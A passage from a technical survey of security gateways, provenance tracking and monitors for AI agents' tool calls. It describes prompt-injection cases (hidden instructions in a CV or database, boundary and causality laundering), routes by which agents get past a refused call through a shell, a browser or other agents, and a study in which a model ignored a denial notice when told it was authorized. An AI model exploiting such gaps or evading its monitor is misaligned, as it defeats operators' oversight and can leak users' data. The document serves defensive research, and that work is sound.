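which means that if the conditions *C*<sub>pre</sub> hold before *p* runs, the conditions *C*<sub>post</sub> hold afterwards. When the agent later proposes an action, another model reads the agent's input, output and context and fills in the arguments. The function then allows or refuses the action.

The proof covers the function but not the model that fills in its arguments. In an example from VeriGuard's prompt, the text asks for an email to `alex@example.com` and "Dona Jhonson", and the expected output lists `dona@example.com` as the second recipient, although that address appears nowhere in the text. Even a correct function would be checking an address that the model had guessed. The model also reads the agent's context, which may include the attacker's instructions.

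On ASB, VeriGuard reduced successful attacks to zero with all four models tested. So did a simpler baseline that asked a language model directly whether the action complied with the policy. But agents completed more of their tasks with VeriGuard than with the baseline, 63.3% compared with 40.2% using Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 85.1% compared with 68.3% using Claude Sonnet 4.

Miculicich and colleagues conclude that strong models have largely solved simple violation detection. The stress test of auto mode suggests that this depends heavily on the kind of violation. ASB supplies 400 special attack tools, and a call to one of them is much easier to notice than a wrong sentence in an ordinary email. On Mind2Web-SC, which tests rules about what particular users may do on websites, about 9% of VeriGuard's blocks with GPT-4o were mistakes.

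### Deciding by where the text came from

A gateway can avoid interpreting a text if it has a record of where the text came from. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary et al., 2026) uses the call `send_email(to, body)` to show why this record matters. The call may be safe when the body depends only on a public document, but it is unsafe when the body depends on both an untrusted document and a sensitive file, because the untrusted document may have contained an instruction to send the file.

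CaMeL builds such a record by dividing the agent's work between two models:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request but no outside data. It writes a Python program that contains all the tool calls.
2. An interpreter runs the program. When the program has to summarize or extract something from untrusted text, the interpreter gives that text to a quarantined model, which has no tools.
3. The interpreter stores the quarantined model's answer in a variable, with tags that record its source and who may receive it.
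4. Before each tool call, policy functions check the tags on the arguments and allow or refuse the call.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that an injected instruction that reaches the quarantined model can change only the value of a variable, so it can't add a tool call to the program. But that value may be the whole body of a message, and CaMeL restricts where a text can go without checking whether it is true. For example, if a user asks for a summary of job applicants and one applicant has hidden instructions in a CV, the summary may go to the right person and still praise the wrong candidate.

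The tags also have to stay attached to values through every step of the program. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that CaMeL's interpreter treated an untrusted value as trusted once the program had inserted it into a string, which is how programs build most messages. They also found a leak through a branch that the program doesn't take. If a program sets a variable to "false" only when a customer's balance is low, an unchanged variable reveals that the balance is high. CaMeL adds a tag only when an assignment runs, so the unchanged variable still counts as public.

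### Instructions to another agent

CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent passes work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each running CaMeL with GPT-5.2. An orchestrator assigned work to one agent that read a database of job applicants and another that sent notifications. The user asked for a summary to be sent to Julie on Slack, but the researchers had hidden an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

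The first two agents behaved correctly, because their privileged models never read the database. The orchestrator's program then put the summary into its request to the notification agent:

```python
notification_agent(f"Send this to Julie on Slack: {summary}")
```

The notification agent treated the entire string as its user's request. Its privileged model read the hidden instruction and added an email to the outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering because text that one agent treats as untrusted data reaches the next agent as a trusted instruction.

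Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each request two separate parts:

```python
notification_agent(
    message="Send the summary to Julie on Slack.",
    variables={"summary": summary},
)
```

The receiving agent's privileged model reads `message` but not the contents of `variables`. The interpreter rejects any `message` that depends on tool output. This fixed rule checks where the text came from, so the interpreter doesn't have to predict how the notification agent would react to a hostile summary. The receiver must also keep the two parts separate, so the method can't protect a message sent to another company's agent if that agent puts everything it receives into one prompt.

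The researchers tested five models on 949 attacked tasks each. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. Without protection, the rate varied widely between models, with 36.1% of attacks succeeding against GPT-4.1 and none against GPT-5.5. The attacks came from an existing benchmark and didn't adapt to the defence, so the GPT-5.5 result in particular is weak evidence that a determined attacker would fail.

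### What origin checks cost

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL and Multi-CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, where an orchestrator delegates professional tasks to four specialist agents. Running CaMeL in each agent reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered the share by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest.

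These figures are for CaMeL without its policy functions, so they cover only the separation of plans from data. An operator who wants to stop private data from reaching the wrong recipient also needs the policies. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two models. The agents completed 66.7% and 70.8% of the tasks without policies, and both completed 37.5% with them. There were only 16 tasks, each run three times, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

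The loss is large because legitimate tasks often depend on untrusted text. Palumbo and colleagues compared two ways of handling this in FORGE, a monitor that records which messages and tool results may have influenced each action. An information-flow policy refused any consequential call once untrusted content had entered the agent's context. A finer provenance policy asked whether the user had requested this effect and whether the target came from an acceptable source. The agent used GPT-4o on AgentDojo, and in every condition the harness repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results:

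| Added defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| Tool filter | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| Information-flow policy | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| Provenance policy | 0.9% | 62.5% |

The finer policy almost doubled the number of completed tasks and let through about as few attacks as the coarser one, but it still prevented the agent from completing about a quarter of the tasks it could do without either policy. The benchmark counts some attacks as successful when the agent attempts the attacker's calls, even if FORGE blocks them. Without those cases, the attack success rates fall to 0.3% for the information-flow policy and 0.2% for the provenance policy. The remaining attacks worked through the agent's final answer to the user, which FORGE did not check in this test. That answer is also a natural-language field, and a gateway for tool calls never receives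 it.

A gateway can't apply any of these policies on its own. An MCP call contains the text of the email but no record of its sources, so the harness or interpreter has to supply one. If the agent's model has read everything in a single conversation, the record can only list all of it as a possible influence, as FORGE does.

### What the text can't settle

Garby and colleagues built an agent whose program can endorse a value, which means declaring in advance that it will trust a particular piece of untrusted data. Attackers got past even the origin checks in two of 1,296 runs, both on the same task. The user had asked the agent to read a text file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with another payment request.

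A genuine bill and a false one can be identical except for the account number, so reading the text more carefully would not help. Checking the bill's origin doesn't help either, because both come from the same file. Without endorsement, the agent blocked the attack but could no longer pay the genuine bill. Garby and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers had met the same case and placed it outside their threat model. A gateway needs another source to check whether the account belongs to the supplier, such as a list of earlier payees or a person who telephones the supplier.

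A gateway also can't detect a hidden meaning by inspecting the text alone. Suppose an attacker has told an agent to write "Thursday" when a bid is above a million dollars and "Friday" when it is below. "See you on Thursday" then reveals that the bid is above a million dollars, but nothing in the sentence indicates this. If the harness had tracked which data influenced the sentence, that record could show that it depended on the bid.

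The effect of a request also depends on its receiver. "Please reset the password for this account" is routine at a help desk where staff verify the caller's identity, but a security breach at one where an agent resets any account on request. To tell the two apart, the gateway would need to know which tools and checks the receiver has, and these can change after the gateway approves the message.

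## Does the gateway know what an approved call will do?

A tool call can have short, simple arguments and still do something the gateway can't predict, because the effect depends on the tool's code and on the records of the service behind it. The effects of system calls are easier to predict. The Unix interface is complex, but it has a manual, and its basic file operations have kept their meaning for decades.

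### Thousands of interfaces

Tools have no such common manual. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected the whole public MCP registry, a directory where anyone can publish a tool server under a name. In August 2026 it listed 21,643 servers, 8,900 of which had published more than one version. Of those, 51.1% had changed their description, software package or network address between versions. In 40.6% the change was silent, meaning the identifiers stayed the same while the content or destination changed. Rewording a description counts as a silent change, so many of these changes may be harmless.

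More seriously, 370 servers had moved to a different host while keeping their registry names. Some may only have changed hosting companies. But MCP doesn't notify installed clients of such a move, so a gateway that trusts a server by its registry name would keep approving calls to whoever runs the new host.

Kraishan could not count changes to the tools themselves because the registry's records have no field for tool definitions. To know what a tool's schema was on the day of approval, an operator needs to have kept a copy.

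Some servers don't last long enough to change. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 41.6% of the internet-facing MCP servers it had confirmed were gone about 72 hours later. Many may have been tests that nobody meant to keep running, so the figure is a poor guide to commercial services.

A tool can also do something its developer never intended. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, examined 1,899 open-source servers, of which 343 came from the official MCP collection and 1,556 from GitHub. They used SonarQube, a general program for finding faults in source code, and a scanner made for MCP:

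| Finding | Share of servers |
|---|---|
| General vulnerabilities, most often exposed credentials | 7.2% |
| Tool poisoning (instructions to the model hidden in a tool's description) | 5.5% |
| Serious bugs | 14.4% |
| Serious signs of code that is hard to maintain | 66% |

Neither scanner tests whether a tool's effects match its description, so the study doesn't show how many tools do something undeclared. Scanners also raise false alarms. When Kraishan manually checked 294 warnings from a different scanner, only 56% were real. The servers in the study by Hasan and colleagues date from June 2025 or earlier, when MCP was about six months old.

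### What a schema leaves open

An input schema constrains only the shape of a call, even when it restricts a value to a range or a fixed list. Two tools with very different effects can therefore have the same schema:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": { "file_id": { "type": "string" } },
  "required": ["file_id"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

Suppose `preview_file` returns the first page of a file and `remove_file` deletes the file. Both tools accept the same arguments, so the gateway can tell them apart only by their names and descriptions. If the developer of `preview_file` adds a line of code that uploads each file to another company, the schema stays the same.

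A tool may also have an output schema. Under the Model Context Protocol, the server must return results that match this schema, and the client should check them. A tool that uploads a file and then returns its first page would pass this check, because the schema constrains only the result.

### Hints about behaviour

MCP lets a developer add four yes-or-no hints, called annotations, about what a tool does. A March blog post by Model Context Protocol (2026) explains them and gives the value that a client should assume when a hint is missing:

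| Hint | Meaning when true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't modify its environment | false |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, not just add to it | true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | false |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside people or systems | true |

The default annotations are the most cautious ones, but a malicious server can mark a tool as read-only and delete files anyway. This is why clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. An earlier version of the specification, reproduced by Glama (2025), applied the same caution to descriptions of tool behaviour in general and called tools "arbitrary code execution".

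The rule doesn't establish which servers are trustworthy. According to Model Context Protocol, most clients treat installing a server as the sign that the user trusts it. Clients therefore often trust the hints even though no one has examined the server.

A gateway can make the wrong decision even when a tool's hint is accurate. The post advises developers to set `destructiveHint` to false for operations that only add something. Sharing a confidential document adds a permission and destroys nothing, so an honest developer would mark the sharing tool as non-destructive. A client that asks for confirmation only before destructive operations would then share the document without asking.

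The post distinguishes hints from contracts. A safety rule that works only when an annotation is true needs a guarantee from the authorization system, the network or the environment where the tool runs. A hint can still help a client decide when to show a warning.

### Changes after approval

Under the Model Context Protocol, a server that supports change notifications should send one when its list of tools changes, but only to clients that have opened a stream to receive it. The list also has a cache lifetime, which is five minutes in the specification's example. A gateway that relies on the cached list could check a call against an outdated definition until that lifetime runs out.

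A gateway can handle changed tool definitions by storing a digest of each definition at approval, fetching the tool list regularly, and suspending any tool whose digest no longer matches. The digest covers the tool's name, description, schema and annotations. Like ETDI's signed definitions, this method can't detect a change to a tool's code if the definition stays the same.

The operator has to run the server to control its code. In the registry data that Kraishan collected, 73.1% of version records name a software package, which an operator can install and keep at one version, and 35.9% give a remote address. Some records have both. The owner of a remote server can replace its code between two calls. MCP also no longer ties a client to one copy of a server, so during an update, two identical calls sent seconds apart could run different versions of the tool.

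Keeping a package at one version prevents changes only in the code that the operator runs. Most useful tools pass the request on to another service, so the call's effect also depends on that service's records.

### One sharing call, many possible effects

Consider an invented document service with this tool call:

```json
{
  "name": "share_item",
  "arguments": {
    "item": "itm_482",
    "with": "finance-team",
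    "role": "reader"
  }
}
```

A manager approves the call, expecting it to let six colleagues read one report. Whether it does so depends on three things that aren't in the message:

- **Folder inheritance.** If `itm_482` is a folder, the service may apply the new permission to every file inside it, including files that someone adds next month.
- **Group membership.** The group `finance-team` may contain another group, with outside accountants in it. Anyone who joins later will also get access, without a further tool call.
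- **The server's credentials.** If the tool server uses the manager's account, the service can refuse to share an item that the manager has no right to share. If the tool server uses an administrator's account for every request, the service will probably allow it.

The first two can be written as a formula. Let *D*(*i*, *s*) be the set of documents that item *i* covers when the service's records are in state *s*, and let *M*(*g*, *s*) be the members of group *g* in that state. If the service accepts the credentials, the people and documents that the call connects are

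*M*(*g*, *s*) × *D*(*i*, *s*),

which means every pairing of a member with a document. For six people and one report, there are six pairs. For a group of 25 and a folder of 40 documents, there are 1,000. The gateway receives *i* and *g* in both cases, but not *s*.

A semantic race can make this worse by changing *s* after the check, but the gateway lacks *s* even when nothing changes. Zhou and Zhang argue more generally that one agent action may trigger effects across several tools, agents and services, and that access control has to be applied wherever those effects can be stopped.

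### How Janus lost track of a socket

The gateway could try to keep its own record of folders and groups. Janus did something similar for sockets, the endpoints that programs use for network communication. In Garfinkel's example, the policy lets a web server bind a socket that uses the TCP network protocol to port 80, so the server can receive connections there. The server may also create sockets that use another protocol, UDP, for instance to look up internet names, but may not bind them.

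Janus recorded the protocol of each socket when the program created it, and consulted this record when the program later called `bind`. A malicious program could exploit that in five steps:

1. It creates a UDP socket and gets descriptor 6. Janus records descriptor 6 as UDP.
2. It creates a TCP socket and gets descriptor 7. Janus records descriptor 7 as TCP.
3. It closes descriptor 7.
4. It calls `dup2(6, 7)`, which makes descriptor 7 refer to the same UDP socket as descriptor 6. Janus doesn't update its record.
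5. It calls `bind` on descriptor 7 for port 80. Janus finds TCP in its record and allows the call, so the program binds a UDP socket.

The developers could have added `dup2` to the calls that update the record, but they would also have had to find every other call that duplicates a descriptor. Instead, they changed Janus to query the kernel for the socket's protocol when needed. Besides warning against keeping copies of kernel state, Garfinkel advises designing policies that depend on as little state as possible.

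A gateway's copy would be harder to maintain than the one in Janus. The confined program changed its descriptors through system calls, and Janus could have intercepted all of them. But an administrator can add someone to `finance-team` through the document service's website without any tool call passing through the gateway, so even a gateway that handled every tool perfectly would have an outdated list of members.

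### When a gateway can ask the service

The Janus fix works for a gateway if the service can provide the relevant facts and the gateway has credentials to request them. Before approving `share_item`, the gateway could look up whether `itm_482` is a folder and who belongs to `finance-team`. Someone has to write separate code for each service so that the gateway can make these requests and interpret the responses, including any that contain groups within groups. A company could reasonably do this for its own document service, but not for hundreds of servers from the registry.

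The gateway should send the query to the document service, not to the tool server, because a malicious tool server could return a false list. This choice didn't arise for Janus, because the kernel it queried also carried out the call. The gateway's account also needs permission to read everything that affects the answer. If it can't read the accountants' group, it may get a list that looks complete but is missing people. Even a complete list can go out of date before the tool server acts.

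MCP has no standard request for finding out what a particular call would do. Model Context Protocol lists a draft proposal for preflight checks, SEP-1862, and leaves open whether annotations should be able to change between calls.

The July 2026 version has a partial substitute. A tool server can respond to a call by asking for more input, and the client repeats the call with the answer. In Model Context Protocol's release announcement, the head of product at Supabase, a database company, writes that this lets its tools ask the user to confirm the cost of a new project or a query that would delete data. A sharing tool could look up the folder and the group and ask, "Share 40 documents with 25 people?" That question would help the manager far more than a list of the call's arguments. But the developer has to build the question into the tool, and a malicious server can put false numbers in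 it.

The repeated call can also contain data that the gateway can't interpret. When a server asks for more input, it may include a `requestState` string, which the client sends back with the answer. In the specification's example, this string is Base64 text that decodes to `{"location":"New York"}`, which repeats the call's argument. If a server took the location from that copy, a gateway that checked only `arguments` would not have checked the value the server used. SiliconANGLE reports that the security company Akamai similarly warns that servers can't blindly trust state that comes back through the client.

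### Handles show which object, not what it contains

Before July 2026, an MCP server could keep a shopping basket in a session, which the client identified in an HTTP header. Two calls to `checkout` could therefore have identical bodies but buy different things. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) replaced sessions with handles, so the basket's identifier is now in the call itself.

This lets the gateway log which basket the agent bought and limit an approval to that basket. The gateway can also refuse any handle that didn't come from an earlier call in the same task, which would stop a web page from directing the agent to another basket.

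To enforce that rule, the gateway has to record the handles that `create_basket` returns. This is safer than Janus's record of sockets, because later events can't change which call created a handle. But if the gateway also recorded that the basket held one item for 20 euros, it would repeat the `dup2` mistake, because another person with access could add an item, or the price could change, without a message passing through the gateway. For a spending limit, the tool needs an argument that sets a maximum total, like `max_price` in the ticket example.

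Handles also give the model more text that an attacker may want. The Model Context Protocol describes a handle as a name, not a capability, meaning that knowing it shouldn't be enough to use it. But if a server doesn't authenticate its callers, anyone who has the handle can use the basket, so the specification recommends handles that are hard to guess and that expire. If the agent copies one of these handles into an email, the recipient could use it until it expires.

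### Declared effects and the limits of proof

Before accepting a tool, operators can require a declaration of its effects, a signed definition, or an adapter, which is code that translates between the gateway's policy and the tool. For `share_item`, an adapter could refuse folders and replace `finance-team` with the addresses of its six current members. The call would then name one document and six people, so later changes to the group would not affect who gets access. However, people often share with a group so that new members get access automatically, and this adapter would prevent that.

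*Agenra* develops the idea of declared effects in detail. Each tool's declaration maps its arguments to an effect. For example, `Send` has the effect `message.send` on the address in `recipient`. Both the user's permissions and a separate list from the application must allow the effect, and each sets its own limit on how often the effect can occur.

In the paper's example, an agent may send the public part of a confidential report to Alice once. A trusted function, `Sanitize`, selects the public fields, and a designated directory supplies the address. The agent refers to stored results in the `Send` call instead of writing text into it, so the monitor can check where each result came from. If the body came from `Sanitize`, the address matches the directory's, and both lists have a send remaining, the monitor deducts it and then runs the mail tool. A failed attempt also uses up the permission,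 because the message may have gone out before the error.

The core of the monitor is written in Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs about code. Some of the proofs concern whether every sequence of calls that a policy allowed still works after the policy is revised. The researchers tested the checks on 51 revisions they wrote. The checks certified all 21 that preserved the old sequences and none of the 30 that didn't. A revision can preserve the old sequences and still be unsafe. For example, raising the limit on sends passes the check but allows Alice to receive the report twice.

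These guarantees depend on several assumptions:

- Tools perform only their declared effects.
- The application has supplied correct declarations, data classifications and lookup rules.
- The Python code that translates policies and passes calls to the tools works correctly, since the proofs don't cover it.
- The monitor handles one call at a time.
- When the proofs compare two policies, external services return the same results under both.

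Assuming that tools perform only their declared effects doesn't let the gateway determine what an approved call will do. If `Sanitize` fails to remove a salary, the monitor still labels its output public. If an attacker has changed Alice's address in the directory, the monitor will work as designed but enforce the wrong address. If a developer declares that `share_item` affects the group named in `with`, the monitor will check the name `finance-team`, regardless of how many people and documents the service connects.

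Even when the declarations are correct, a policy that omits a requirement can allow unwanted calls. An earlier version of the report policy checked only that the body was public and the address was Alice's, so the agent could send unrelated public text. Requiring the body to come from `Sanitize` still let the agent run `Sanitize` on an attacker's document and use its only send on the result. Preventing that took another rule about where the input to `Sanitize` came from.

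The value of a declaration also depends on who writes it. If the server's developer writes it and nobody checks it, it is just another hint, though more precisely worded. If the operator writes it, the operator has to study the tool's code or test its behaviour. Rashidi finds that every enforcement mechanism in his survey assumes an honest policy author. He also describes AgentBound, which automatically derives policies for MCP servers from their source code. This could save much of the work for open-source servers, but a remote server may run different code from the published version. The operator can confine a local server, but not the document service it calls.

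An operator with three internal tools can check their declarations by hand. It is safest to assume that an unchecked tool can do anything its credentials permit. The operator can then limit the damage by giving the tool server an account that can share only certain documents, and only with people inside the company. The document service would enforce those limits using its own current records of folders and groups.

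## Can the agent reach the same resource another way, and what follows a refusal?

An agent that has another route to a document service can get around a gateway's rules, because those rules apply only to requests that pass through the gateway. Limits set in the document service itself apply to every request it receives. After a refusal, the agent keeps working on its task, so it may try another route.

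### Routes that Janus did not watch

Most monitors guard the obvious ways to reach a file, such as `open` and `rename`. Garfinkel calls these direct paths and gives four examples of indirect paths that developers tend to overlook:

- **Core dumps.** A program that may not open any file can still create one by crashing, because the kernel saves the program's memory to disk.
- **Named sockets.** Programs on one Unix machine can communicate through a socket that has a name in the file system. Creating the socket adds that name to a directory, which is enough to make a lock file (a file that tells other programs to wait).
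- **Descriptor passing.** A process can send an open descriptor to another process through such a socket. Suppose one process may read private files but not use the network, and another may use the network but not read the files. If the file reader passes on its descriptor, private data can leave the machine even though each process has a sensible policy.
- **Helper processes.** The Name Service Cache Daemon, `nscd`, looks up user accounts for other programs. A confined program that can use its socket may get account data without opening the account file. If the program can also create sockets in that directory, it can impersonate `nscd` and give other programs false account data.

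Garfinkel advises developers to work out what processes can do together as well as alone. The same applies to agents. An agent allowed to read personnel records can pass a download link to another that is allowed to send email, and separate policies for the two wouldn't prevent the leak.

### Three failed attempts to forbid an attack

The Janus developers considered stopping the symbolic-link race by subsetting, that is, by forbidding some file operations and allowing the rest. Garfinkel goes through three rules that fail to protect `/tmp/baz`, the file that the program in his example may only read:

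1. **Forbid the program to create links to restricted files.** A suitable link may already exist, or another process may create one. The program can rename that link to `/tmp/foo` at the right moment.
2. **Forbid creating and renaming links.** The program can rename the whole directory `/tmp` to `/quux` and put another directory in its place. If the new directory contains a link named `foo` that leads to `../quux/baz`, the program gets write access to the protected file without having touched a link.
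3. **Forbid access through links.** Janus checks that the file isn't a link, and adds a flag to `open` that makes the kernel refuse if it has become one. But the flag covers only the last part of the path. In `/tmp/foo`, the directory `tmp` could itself be a link.

Garfinkel concludes that subsetting alone probably can't solve the problem in general. The solutions he suggests, such as the file-opening proxy, change how the program gets its files.

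The rules failed because their author judged operations separately. Let *E*(*S*) be everything a program can bring about with any sequence of operations from the set *S*. For two operations *a* and *b*,

*E*({*a*}) ∪ *E*({*b*}) ⊆ *E*({*a*, *b*}),

and the right-hand side can be much larger. Suppose an operator removes an agent's `delete_file` tool because deletion is permanent, but keeps `move_file` and `empty_trash`. Moving a file is reversible, and emptying the trash removes only what somebody has already discarded. Together, the two tools can permanently delete any file that the agent can move.

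### A blocked tool and an open shell

A monitor at the kernel's entry point can catch every system call, but one placed elsewhere may miss some. In *Clair Obscur*, Gómez Moreno, Moutafis and colleagues (2025) examined two recent interposers that gain speed by rewriting a program's machine instructions so that its calls go to the monitor first. Neither could reliably catch every call. One, zpoline, rewrites only the code present when the program starts, so it misses calls from code that the program loads or generates later.

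A tool gateway has no such entry point. Suppose a company lets an agent propose changes to a code repository but wants a person to merge them. The gateway refuses `merge_change`, but the agent may still be able to merge through:

- a shell on a machine where a developer has stored repository credentials
- a browser in which an employee is logged in to the repository
- another agent that has permission to merge
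- a second tool server for the same repository, which a developer has installed without telling the operator

The gateway's log would show one refused call and no merge, so an auditor who relied on it would conclude that the rule had worked.

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such routes in three coding agents. It listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a credentials file, and determined which of them each configuration could produce by any route. OpenCode's Plan mode stops the main agent from using the built-in file editor, but the agent could still produce the same 537 outcomes as in the ordinary Build mode, because it kept its shell and could delegate work to other agents. One of these helpers, whose role is to explore code, could produce all 537 alone. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes the shell, which reduced the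 possible outcomes from 552 to 76.

Chen and colleagues also found ways around the checks that Codex and OpenCode apply to individual commands. In Codex, a sandbox still protected files outside the project, so the agent needed a reviewer's approval to delete them. OpenCode had no sandbox around its shell, so its agent no longer needed approval. The study covers particular versions of these products and shows that such workarounds are possible, but it doesn't estimate how often an agent would use them.

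### What complete mediation requires

For a gateway to meet Anderson's second requirement, the deployment has to satisfy three conditions:

1. Only the gateway, or the tool servers behind it, hold credentials for the protected services.
2. The agent's environment can send network traffic only to the gateway and a short list of approved destinations.
3. The agent can use only registered tools. This includes the harness's built-in tools and any other agents it can ask for help.

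In the merge example, the first condition would stop the agent from merging through the shell or the browser, since a logged-in browser session is a credential too, but the agent could still ask the other agent to merge. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for running agents on a company's servers, therefore puts the gateway between an agent and both its peers and its tool servers, and allows only tool servers from an internal registry. The network restriction is necessary even if the agent has no credentials, because an attacker can ask it to send data to a site that doesn't require them.

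GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a working system that comes close to these conditions. The system runs agents that maintain code repositories. Its designers assume that an agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't, and write that agents have a "surprisingly deep toolbox of tricks" for completing tasks. The agent runs in its own container, and a firewall controls its internet access. A gateway in a separate container starts the tool servers and holds their credentials, while a proxy holds the credentials for the language model. The agent can read the machine's files, except those the system hides, but can't change most of them.

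The agent also can't change the repository directly. Its tools put proposed changes in a buffer, and the system checks them only after the agent has exited. The system discards operations that the workflow's author hasn't allowed, enforces limits such as three proposed code changes per run, and removes secrets from the text.

Even with this design, a coding agent needs compilers and software packages, and every network destination it can download from is another possible route out. GitHub's threat model excludes covert channels, which carry signals through something not intended for communication. The design also depends on the firewall, proxy, gateway, kernel and container software all working correctly. By Anderson's standard, they are all part of the monitor, and together they are much harder to test completely than the gateway's policy code alone.

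### From ignored errors to new plans

Many programs handle a refused system call badly. Garfinkel found several common FreeBSD server programs that ignored a failed `setuid`, the call they use to give up administrator rights. Other programs ignored failures of the calls that reduce their resource limits or their rights over a descriptor. He recommends allowing calls that give up rights. If the monitor must refuse `setuid`, it should stop the program.

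A misleading error can also cause trouble. On Solaris, the tracing interface let a monitor return only `EINTR`, the code for an interrupted call, when blocking a call. Programs normally retry interrupted calls, so some repeated the forbidden call indefinitely.

An agent reads a refusal as text and uses it to plan its next step. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 tasks under security restrictions that the operating system enforced. The agents received only ordinary errors, with no explanation of the policy. Some retried, some looked for another method and some gave up. Under the strictest policy, Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 percentage points. Grok 4.5's fell by 7.1 points, but its average cost per task rose by 167.3%. Most of the additional failures were timeouts or wrong solutions, so the agents usually kept working instead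 of reporting early that they were blocked. This resembles the `EINTR` problem, except that the operator also pays for every attempt.

An agent is sometimes right to look for another method after a refusal. The researchers found that 82 of the 89 tasks were still possible under the strictest policy, but 32 of these needed a different solution from the benchmark's own. An agent that stopped at the first error would have failed such tasks unnecessarily. The other seven were impossible without breaking the policy, so the right response was to report the obstacle. *AgentHeal* (2026), which tests web agents at access barriers, makes a similar distinction. In its tests, an agent that has no acceptable source available should report this honestly, or ask the user to unlock the page if only the user can.

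A clear reason for the refusal can help the agent choose the right next step. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a shop's agent that tries to exchange an order before the customer has agreed. The monitor refuses, names the rule and suggests asking the customer to confirm. Once the customer has confirmed, the agent sends the call again and the monitor allows it.

On τ²-bench, the researchers compared refusals that included the rule and a hint with bare refusals, which included only a notice that the call had not run. Agents recovered 48 blocked actions with the rule and hint, compared with 34 after bare refusals. The share of completed tasks rose from 68.9% to 70.9%. Four of the five models improved, but the largest model's completion rate fell from 75.9% to 71.2%. Each model attempted each task only once per condition, so these differences may be partly chance. The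 test also doesn't show whether an attacker could use the hints to find gaps in the policy.

An honest agent may also retry without noticing that it needs new permission. Yu and colleagues describe a customer who confirmed a flight booking, which then failed because of a formatting error. When the agent silently tried again, the policy gate blocked the retry because the failed attempt had used up the confirmation. The agent told the customer that the gate had blocked the booking, and it gave a human colleague the case and the name of the rule. Asking the customer to confirm again might have been enough.

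Models differ in how much they heed a tool's refusal. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested a search tool that could report that it had found no answer, instead of returning irrelevant passages. With this tool, three models declined to answer 83.7% of the unanswerable questions, up from 24.4%, while the rate for Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%. A refusal of permission might have a different effect. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) had agents connect to a computer that displayed a notice denying them access but didn't enforce it. All of them stopped, but the most capable model continued when the system prompt claimed that the owner had authorized the task. An operator therefore can't rely on a notice in place of an enforced block.

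### What a refusal can reveal

*Causality Laundering* describes a way to extract information from refusals. The attacker controls text that the agent reads, such as a tool result or a tool's description, but can't change the monitor, the agent's code or the system prompt. The attack has four steps:

1. The attacker's text tells the agent to read a protected file.
2. The monitor refuses the call.
3. The agent draws a conclusion from the refusal. For example, "permission denied" instead of "file not found" suggests that the file exists.
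4. The agent puts this conclusion in a permitted message to the attacker.

The tool returned no protected data, so a monitor that tracks only returned data has no reason to block the message. The paper defines causality laundering as a case where no returned data connects the refused action to the later one, but the later action would have been different if the agent hadn't tried the refused action or seen the refusal.

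One refusal reveals little, but an attacker can have the agent try many files or tools. If each attempt can get one of two replies, *n* attempts can produce up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> patterns of replies, and the pattern can show which resources exist and which rules protect them. The agent can also disguise a result before sending it, for instance by using a calculator tool to turn it into a number.

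ARM, the gateway that the paper presents, has four policy layers:

- Fixed limits refuse protected file paths, text that looks like a credential, string arguments over 10,000 characters, and more than 100 calls to one tool in a session. They also refuse a tool whose schema has changed since its first use.
- A provenance graph records calls, results, individual fields of results, and refused calls, and links each result to the calls that use it.
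- Automatic rules based on the tool's schema restrict likely hiding places for data. For example, an optional text argument may have at most 50 characters.
- The operator's own rules specify permitted tools, argument values and numbers of calls.

The graph has two uses. It assigns each piece of data *u* one of five trust levels, *τ*(*u*), and gives a call *c* the lowest level among all the data that led to it:

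MinTrust(*c*) = min *τ*(*u*), for all data *u* that contributed to *c*.

ARM refuses the call if this value is below a set threshold. To catch causality laundering, ARM adds a link, called a counterfactual edge, from each refused call to the next call the agent makes. If a path through such an edge leads to the current call, ARM refuses the current call.

The author evaluated ARM on three scenarios written by hand. In one, the agent tried to read a protected file and then tried to reveal by email that the file existed. In another, a formatting tool hid the untrusted source of a payment instruction. In the third, a contact record had a trusted name but an untrusted email address. ARM blocked the harmful final call in all three scenarios and took less than a millisecond to check each call. A simpler monitor, which only checked whether a value had appeared in earlier tool calls, allowed all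 three harmful calls.

These results show that the graph works as designed, but not how well it would protect a real agent. Each scenario was built around one feature that the simpler monitor lacked. The test didn't use a language model, so it can't show how often agents would leak information this way or how many harmless calls ARM would refuse.

The file scenario is also weak because ARM refuses the read when the path matches a protected pattern, whether or not the file exists. The refusal shows that a rule covers the path, but the emailed claim that the file exists would be a guess.

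The counterfactual edge is a crude rule because ARM can't observe the model's reasoning. The paper acknowledges that ARM may block a harmless call that just happens to follow a refusal, and may miss a leak that comes several calls later. Under this rule, the shop's agent might be unable to resend its exchange request after the customer had confirmed. Read literally, the published algorithm could also treat that second refusal as a reason to refuse the next call, and so on. Elsewhere, the paper describes the check as applying to calls that send data out or change something, which would at least let the agent continue reading.

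### Explain the refusal or hide the tool?

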